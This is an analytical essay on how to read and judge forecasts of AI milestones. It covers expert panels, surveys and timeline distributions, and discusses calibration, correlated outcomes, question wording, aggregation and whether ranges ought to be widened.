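The panel's most striking miss was on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the probabilities panelists gave in August and September 2025 that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them by three dates.

| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
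|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The next day the communities behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof came 14 months after the survey, before the date at which the median expert's probability reached 10%.

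The question resolves to yes only when the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports a solution found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped substantially. If people found the solution with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without the AI. In an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge said he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, which makes the second condition look easy to meet.

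The wait for official recognition may have lowered some of the forecasts. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, and many panelists with low forecasts thought this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible whatever AI could do. The question is about a reported solution, not the prize, but these panelists may have been forecasting how quickly the institute would act as well as how quickly AI would progress. Their low forecasts are therefore weaker evidence that they underestimated AI.

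The middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 10% to 50% for 2030. That range is a spread of opinions, so a yes-or-no outcome can't fall inside or outside it. An expert who said 50% gave the event five times the probability of one who said 10%, but one event is little evidence that the first is a better forecaster. The median of 60% for 2040 was not wrong either, because it was for a later date and most of its probability was for years after 2030.

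A Metaculus question on the same problems, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), is stricter. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In one listed forecast, the crowd's P50 was December 2035 and its P75 was August 2045. The crowd gave 26.5% to all the years before 2030, so its P25 was before 2030, but we can't tell from the published range whether a proof in 2027 would come before or after it. Alpöge's proof may not count, since he guided the work.

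### What a few linked outcomes can show

Early results from questions about milestones tend to exaggerate how often forecasters were too cautious. A forecast of 33% by 2030 can turn out to be too low at any time, but nobody can show it was too high until the end of 2030. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its questions had the same end date, and its misses were more evenly split between too high and too low.

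The outcomes are also linked, since one improvement in AI models can raise scores on many tests at once. By the same arithmetic as for a project's correlated tasks, *n* questions whose errors all have correlation ρ are worth only about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. At a correlation of 0.5, the tournament's four AI questions are worth 1.6, and even 40 such questions would be worth less than two.

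This greatly weakens the comparison between the tournament's two groups. If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If they were a single event, with probability 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters (each group's average), the ratio would be only about 2.5.

The same link makes it hard to tell whether a forecast's centre was too low or its range too narrow. If the superforecasters' forecasts are treated as bell curves, their probabilities put the four outcomes 1.3, 1.5, 0.8 and 2.0 standard deviations above their central forecasts. These errors average 1.4 standard deviations, and because they are all in one direction and of similar size, it looks as if the centre was too low.

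The four errors could equally reflect a single surprise. A calibrated forecaster whose four errors always moved together would be at least 1.4 standard deviations too low about one time in 12. Overconfidence about the overall pace of AI would produce the same pattern, because it would make the range for every benchmark too narrow. Doubling the widths of the ranges would have reduced the average error to an unremarkable 0.7 standard deviations, but moving their centres up would also have worked. Four linked benchmarks aren't enough to tell which correction was right, and the choice matters if AI progress later slows.

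Scoring whole distributions gives more information than counting how many medians events have overtaken. Metaculus analysed its AI questions this way and found that its forecasts beat simple baselines, and that forecasters did better on quantities than on yes-or-no questions. Critics had called the yes-or-no results close to chance. Metaculus replied that its Brier score was 0.207, whereas always answering 50% scores 0.25. Forecasts that beat a baseline contain information, but their ranges can still be too narrow.

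LEAP's individual ranges could eventually provide a proper test of calibration. A panelist whose 50% ranges contain the truth only a third of the time, as the Harvard students' did, would have about a 48% chance of getting six or fewer hits on 20 independent questions, compared with 6% for a calibrated panelist. LEAP asks enough questions to collect 20 ranges from each panelist within months, but many of the outcomes won't be known until 2030 or 2040. The outcomes are also correlated, so 20 questions provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones.

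Questions that resolve sooner would make calibration easier to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of each type of forecaster's calibration. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced plans for autumn 2026 to add fractile questions to ForecastBench, its test of human and AI forecasters. Such records may still be a poor guide to distant forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks.

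## Reading an AI timeline distribution

A timeline distribution spreads probability over the years in which AI might reach a stated level. Nobody can check the calibration of these forecasts yet, because the event hasn't happened, and forecasts of next year's test scores are a poor substitute. A reader can still learn a lot from how the forecasters chose the event, combined opinions, worded the question and picked which middle value to quote. Each of these choices can move the headline date by years, and sometimes by decades, so it makes sense to examine them before asking whether the range is too narrow.

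### Different events under one name

People who compare "timelines" are often comparing dates for different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including when an AI first has some particular ability, when AI takes over AI research, when AI first has a large effect on the physical world, and when people can no longer change the outcome. Any two of these might be years apart.

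The best-known survey of AI researchers shows how much the wording matters. In its 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Yet the original analysis gives a median of 2047 for tasks and 2110 for occupations, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* He also found that people quote the task result far more often. His reanalysis merges the two questions and gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

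The event that the expert panel LEAP forecasts is a vote by its own members. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming the vote does go that way, the median expert's P25 was 2039, P50 was 2050 and P75 was 2065.

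Quoting 2050 as the experts' date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that no such majority forms this century. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the median near 2057. This calculation is rough, because the medians of separate answers may not be consistent with each other as one person's answers would be. Panelists also had to guess when their colleagues would be convinced, which could be years after such a system appears.

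Some distributions also depend on a condition. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, announced in August 2026 that its future forecasts would assume AI development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible. Until then the group had not been clear about this, and some members had assumed the opposite of what its supplementary materials implied. This condition can easily make a forecast date impossible to check. If governments pause AI development in 2027 and the milestone arrives in 2034, the forecast counts as neither a hit nor a miss.

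### A person, a model or a crowd

A published curve may be one person's opinion, the output of a model, or an average over many people. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts, published in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), mix opinion with a model. They forecast the arrival of an automated coder, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Each author guessed the parameters of a shared computer model, ran it and then adjusted the result by judgment. Their medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

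The adjustments went in different directions. Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probabilities from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown faults in the model. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because extrapolations from AI's speed-up of programmers, AI companies' revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete all gave nearly the same date. That agreement is weak evidence, since he had guessed the inputs to all three. The team acknowledges that its members may have chosen inputs that favoured their existing views.

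A model also covers only the kinds of uncertainty that its authors build into it. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's distribution, the boldest of their model-based ones, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. This is much stronger evidence against a distribution than one miss by an 80% range. The surprise may be smaller than it looks, though, because METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and at 1.3-fold the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.2-fold.

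Kokotajlo and his coauthors changed their forecasts sharply. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, meaning an AI that would lead a company to dismiss all its human researchers. By November, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that some people are overreacting.

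A person's percentile estimates can change even without news, so a range can be less precise than its dates suggest. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader gave early 2031 as his median for the full automation of AI research and development, and mid-2028 as his 25th percentile. After thinking harder about his numbers, he withdrew some of what he had said and added that his views weren't stable on reflection.

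#### What the even split implies

Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variance in LEAP was within people and 51% was between them, so the pooled distribution has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a typical member. Reading the pooled range as one expert's uncertainty makes the experts seem less certain than they are, while reading a typical expert's range as the panel's view leaves out about half of the variance. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024), which uses the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, avoids the first mistake by calculating every statistic separately for each forecaster's distribution and then averaging the results.

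The even split also allows a rough check on the experts' own ranges. If every panelist were calibrated and their errors were independent, their central estimates would be scattered as widely as their own ranges imply, and the split would be about half and half. But panelists read the same papers and see the same new models, so their errors are probably correlated, which makes the spread of their estimates smaller than their typical error. If the correlation is 0.5, the variance of a typical expert's error is twice the variance of the disagreement, and the experts' ranges would have to be about 1.4 times as wide to be calibrated.

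This check can't replace a hit rate, because the correlation of 0.5 is only a guess and some of the disagreement may come from panelists interpreting a question differently. It does show that disagreement as large as the experts' stated uncertainty isn't evidence that their ranges are wide enough.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The researcher survey is also the clearest case of answers depending on how a question is asked. For each milestone, half of the respondents gave the year by which it would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within a set number of years. Psychologists have compared these two formats, fixed-probability and fixed-value questions, in quizzes. The table shows Adamczewski's figures for the question about every task, using each group's median answer.

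| Chance that machines can do every task | Respondents who gave a year | Respondents who gave a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | in 5 years | in 10 years |
| 30% | – | in 20 years |
| 50% | in 20 years | in 40 years |
| 90% | in 50 years | – |

Respondents who gave probabilities put both the 10% point and the median twice as far away as the other group did. In both groups the median is four times as far away as the 10% point, so the form of the question moved the whole lower half of the distribution later without changing its proportions. Widening either group's range would not reconcile their answers.

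The same gap appears in the questions about single occupations. Among respondents who gave a probability, the median estimate was a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among those who instead gave the year when they thought the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. Earlier comparisons slightly favoured fixed values or found no difference, but they measured the width of people's ranges, and these groups disagree mainly about the centre. The choice of years may have influenced the answers. A respondent who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" could take these as the reasonable span and place the 50% point near its far end, while someone asked to name a year isn't shown a span and can choose 15 years.

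#### From three answers to one curve

The published curve also depends on how the answers are fitted. The original analysis fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three numbers. This skewed curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used a more flexible curve that matches every answer exactly, but this barely changed the combined result.

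How an analyst combines the curves matters more. The original analysis averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median probability. His curve starts lower and ends higher, so it looks more confident. His dates of 2048 and 2103 depend partly on using the median, which he says he is very unsure is an improvement.

They also hide wide disagreement. The middle half of the experts gave full automation a probability of 1% to 60% by 2048 and 25% to 100% by 2103. At least a quarter of the respondents therefore either treated automation by 2103 as certain or gave answers that led to a curve implying certainty. Few remedies in the literature on ranges could help someone who leaves no chance of being wrong.

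### Peak, median and mean

Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo published a distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, the P10 is 2027 and the P90 is some time after 2050. By American presidential term, the chances are 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later years. Headlines of "2028" and "2030" would both be accurate, but both would omit the 24% chance of a date beyond the next two terms.

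Timeline distributions usually lean this way, with an early peak and a long tail, because a milestone can't arrive before the forecast is made but can be delayed by decades. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its uncertainty might grow if progress turned out slower than expected. Computing power and the number of researchers should grow more slowly in later years, which would spread the remaining probability over more of those years.

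Putting 2027, 2028 and 2050 into the PERT formulas gives a mean of 2031.5 and a standard deviation of 3.8 years, but neither figure is usable. The formulas treat 2027 and 2050 as the earliest and latest possible dates, while Kokotajlo put about a tenth of his probability before 2027 and another tenth after 2050. The standard deviation is certainly too small, because any distribution with a median of 2030 and a tenth of its probability after 2050 has a standard deviation of at least 5.8 years.

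The mean looks more plausible, but it depends almost entirely on a tail that nobody can estimate well. If the last tenth of the probability averages out at 2060, the mean is three years later than if that tenth lay at the median. If it averages out at 2200, the mean is 17 years later. If there is any chance that AI never reaches the stated level, the distribution has no mean date. This matters for the median LEAP expert, who gives a 20% chance of no AGI vote this century. Averages also behaved badly in the raw answers to the researcher survey, where the mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every task was 1,310 years and the median was 20.

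Readers can also mistake the most likely year for the median. By the time *AI 2027* appeared in 2025, the median of its lead author, Kokotajlo, had moved to 2028, but the scenario kept the earlier date because it was still his most likely year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Readers who took 2027 as his median therefore expected AI sooner than he did. A scenario that follows the most likely course month by month leaves out unexpected delays, so it will tend to finish before the median. For the same reason, a project will probably take longer than the sum of the most likely lengths of its twenty tasks.

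Adamczewski advises never reducing a distribution to its median. If there is room for only one phrase, he would name 2048 to 2103 as the period in which experts expect full automation to become possible. Many people will take this to mean that the outcome should fall within the range, although 40% of the probability lies outside it. Stating that the range holds 60% takes only a few more words.

### Stretching a range

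Suppose that the distribution is one person's, the event is clear, and the P10, P50 and P90 are 2, 6 and 20 years from now. Suppose also that this person's 80% ranges contain the truth only 50% of the time. On a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side and a 50% range extends 0.67, so the range has to be 1.28/0.67, or 1.9, times as wide. As with task lengths, the stretch belongs on a logarithmic scale. With *M* for the median and *s* for the stretch, each end becomes

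$$\text{new end} = M\left(\frac{\text{old end}}{M}\right)^{s}$$

The low end (P10), two years, is a third of the six-year median. Raising 1/3 to the power 1.9 gives about 0.12, so the new low end is 6 × 0.12, or about 0.7 years. The high end is 3.33 times the median. Raising that to the same power gives 9.9, so the new high end is about 59 years. The chance of arrival within two years rises from 10% to 25%.

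The next table compares the stretch with a correction that halves every waiting time, leaving the ratios between them unchanged. The table assumes that the logarithms of the waiting times follow a bell curve on each side of the median.

| | P10, P50 and P90 (years) | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 2, 6, 20 | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Stretched by 1.9 | 0.7, 6, 59 | 14% | 25% | 25% |
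| All times halved | 1, 3, 10 | 10% | 32% | 2% |

Both corrections make early arrival much more likely, so a government that wants to know how soon it should be ready would draw similar conclusions from them. But the stretch makes a wait of more than twenty years two and a half times as likely, while halving the times makes the probability of such a wait almost negligible.

#### Reasons to stretch

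The case for widening is that ranges are too narrow nearly everywhere. About half of the 80% ranges for Norwegian oil fields contained the outcome, so they needed to be 1.9 times as wide if their centres were right. Finance chiefs' ranges for the stock market needed to be 2.7 times as wide. Professional economic forecasters were calibrated up to a year ahead and overconfident beyond that, and nearly all of a timeline distribution lies more than a year ahead. AI forecasters have also just seen a model assign less than 4% probability to something that seems to have happened within three months.

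Widening also protects against an error in the centre whose direction nobody knows, as it did for the statistical models of energy costs.

#### Reasons not to

These hit rates all come from other tasks. Planners of Norwegian state projects would have needed to widen their ranges by a factor of only about 1.2, and trained weather forecasters would not have needed to widen theirs at all. Nobody has measured the factor for professional forecasters of AI milestones, many of whom know about overprecision and may already have widened their ranges. Using the factor of 1.9 from oil production means guessing that they are more like oil production forecasters than like the Norwegian planners or the weather forecasters.

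Many published timeline ranges are already wide. The table gives the three August forecasts for an automated coder and applies the same stretch to each, counting from mid-August.

| | P10 | P50 | P90 | Stretched P10 | Stretched P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 | Oct 2026 | about 2036 |
| Halstead | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 | Sept 2026 | about 2207 |
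| Lifland | Jun 2027 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 | Nov 2026 | about 2468 |

The result is at least arguable for Kokotajlo, whose P90 moves from 2030 to 2036, but absurd for the other two. Halstead's P90 was already 56 times as far away as his P10, and Lifland's was 53 times as far. In Block and Harper's quiz, people who wrote down a guess gave high ends averaging 5.6 times their low ends. A correction suited to the quiz ranges pushes a tail that is already decades long into later centuries. The stretch would also have given each forecaster a 10% chance of an automated coder within three months, which was a bold forecast in August.

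Calendar years can also make a distribution look broad because its centre is far away. Adamczewski's 20% and 80% points are 55 years apart, but counted from the 2023 survey they are 25 and 80 years away, a ratio of about 3. If the logarithm of the number of years follows a bell curve, the corresponding 80% range has a ratio of about 6, which is narrower in proportion than Kokotajlo's ratio of about 9.

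The two sides of a skewed range deserve separate treatment, because a long right tail does not cover an early arrival. Lifland's P90 is 13 times as far away as his median, but his median is only four times as far away as his P10. If one side of these forecasts is too narrow, it is more likely the left, because progress has mostly been faster than forecasters expected.

#### When the centre is at fault

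Forecasters have mostly erred in the same direction, which is also the best argument against stretching, since the fault may lie in the centre of their distributions. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example from one person. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the length of software task that the best AI model would complete half the time at the end of the year. Her P20, P50 and P80 were 15, 24 and 40 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours, and by early March a new one had reached about 12. If the length kept doubling a little less than twice a year, as it had since 2019, it would reach roughly 35 hours by December, close to her P80 even without any acceleration. She wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

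However, the measurement was very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, far wider than Cotra's 60% range for the end of the year, and the test had too few long tasks to separate the best models. A forecaster has to allow for that noise as well as for doubts about progress, because it can make even a forecast with the right centre miss. Her case therefore supports a higher centre and a wider range, but one unfinished year isn't enough to show how much of each she needed.

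Someone who moves the centre also assumes that past errors will continue in the same direction. A forecaster who has just moved every date several years earlier may already have corrected for those errors, and correcting again would count the same evidence twice. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 at the end of 2025 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and to November 2027 by August.

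### The case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the most direct argument for wide distributions. He forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In 2026 he gave a median of 2038, an 80% range of 3 to 100 years ahead, and about a one in five chance of arrival within five years.

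Ord's first reason is that well-informed people from different fields, with different evidence, still give very different dates. Someone with a narrow range implicitly assumes that hardly any of those people could be seeing the matter more clearly, but when equally capable people disagree, the other side is right about half the time. His second reason is that the experts' own distributions are already broad. He points out that even Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of short timelines, gave a range of more than twenty years and still left a one-in-five chance that the date would fall outside it. Forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil made in 2023 had very different medians but overlapped a great deal, and Ord suggests that a mixture of the three would be reasonable.

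Ord also thinks single dates do harm. Most people who hear "four years" will understand roughly three to five, and will call the forecast discredited when the predicted year passes without incident. Officials may use wide uncertainty to justify believing whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

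#### Whether the disagreement counts

The argument depends on treating the people who disagree as equally good judges of this question, but their recent records differ. In Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts, AI experts and company leaders came closer to the actual pace than superforecasters and the public. If that continues, an equal mixture gives too much weight to the people who predict the latest dates. Ord's defenders can answer that 18 months of closely linked results are little evidence about who will be right over twenty years, and that company leaders have commercial reasons for optimism.

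Ord's mixture may also be too wide, because averaging the distributions of calibrated people with independent errors overstates the uncertainty. The mixture's width is right only if the individual forecasters are overconfident or their errors have enough in common. Both seem likely here, but the case for that width then rests partly on the record of narrow ranges, so the doubts about borrowing that record apply to the mixture too. Forecasters whose distributions become public are also not a random sample, since strong views at both extremes attract attention, and the spread between them may exaggerate how much specialists as a whole disagree.

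Critics have also complained that the event Ord forecasts is too vague to score. Two people could look at the same world and disagree for years about whether AI could take it over. He replies that sharper definitions make forecasters focus on details that don't matter, such as whether the law will always reserve some jobs for people. Someone who forecasts when AI can replace 99% of remote workers then has to work out how that date relates to the one that matters for planning. His reply is fair for someone planning a career, but with an event this vague, nobody will be able to say whether his 80% range contained the outcome.

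#### Breadth does not settle what to do

Some people who accept a broad distribution still disagree with Ord about its consequences. Someone who gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five has a fairly broad distribution, but may still want most effort to go into preparing for early arrival. They would argue that work aimed at the next few years achieves more because few people are doing it, less will have changed since the planning began, and an early arrival would be more dangerous. They would also argue that this work would be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI came early. Ord agrees that governments and civil society should prepare more for early arrival, but he suspects that AI safety specialists already focus heavily on it and may be neglecting work that takes longer to produce results.

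His example is a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have its effect. With a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, so a good enough project is still easily worth doing. Someone who accepts the top of the November range, a 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, would expect the book to keep no more than 35% of its value if that AI also cut short its influence. Both people can have wide distributions. They disagree about whether to write the book because their centres are years apart, and widening either distribution would only partly close that gap. Mowshowitz's advice applies to both. He rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows and any plan that has no fallback if the crucial events come later.
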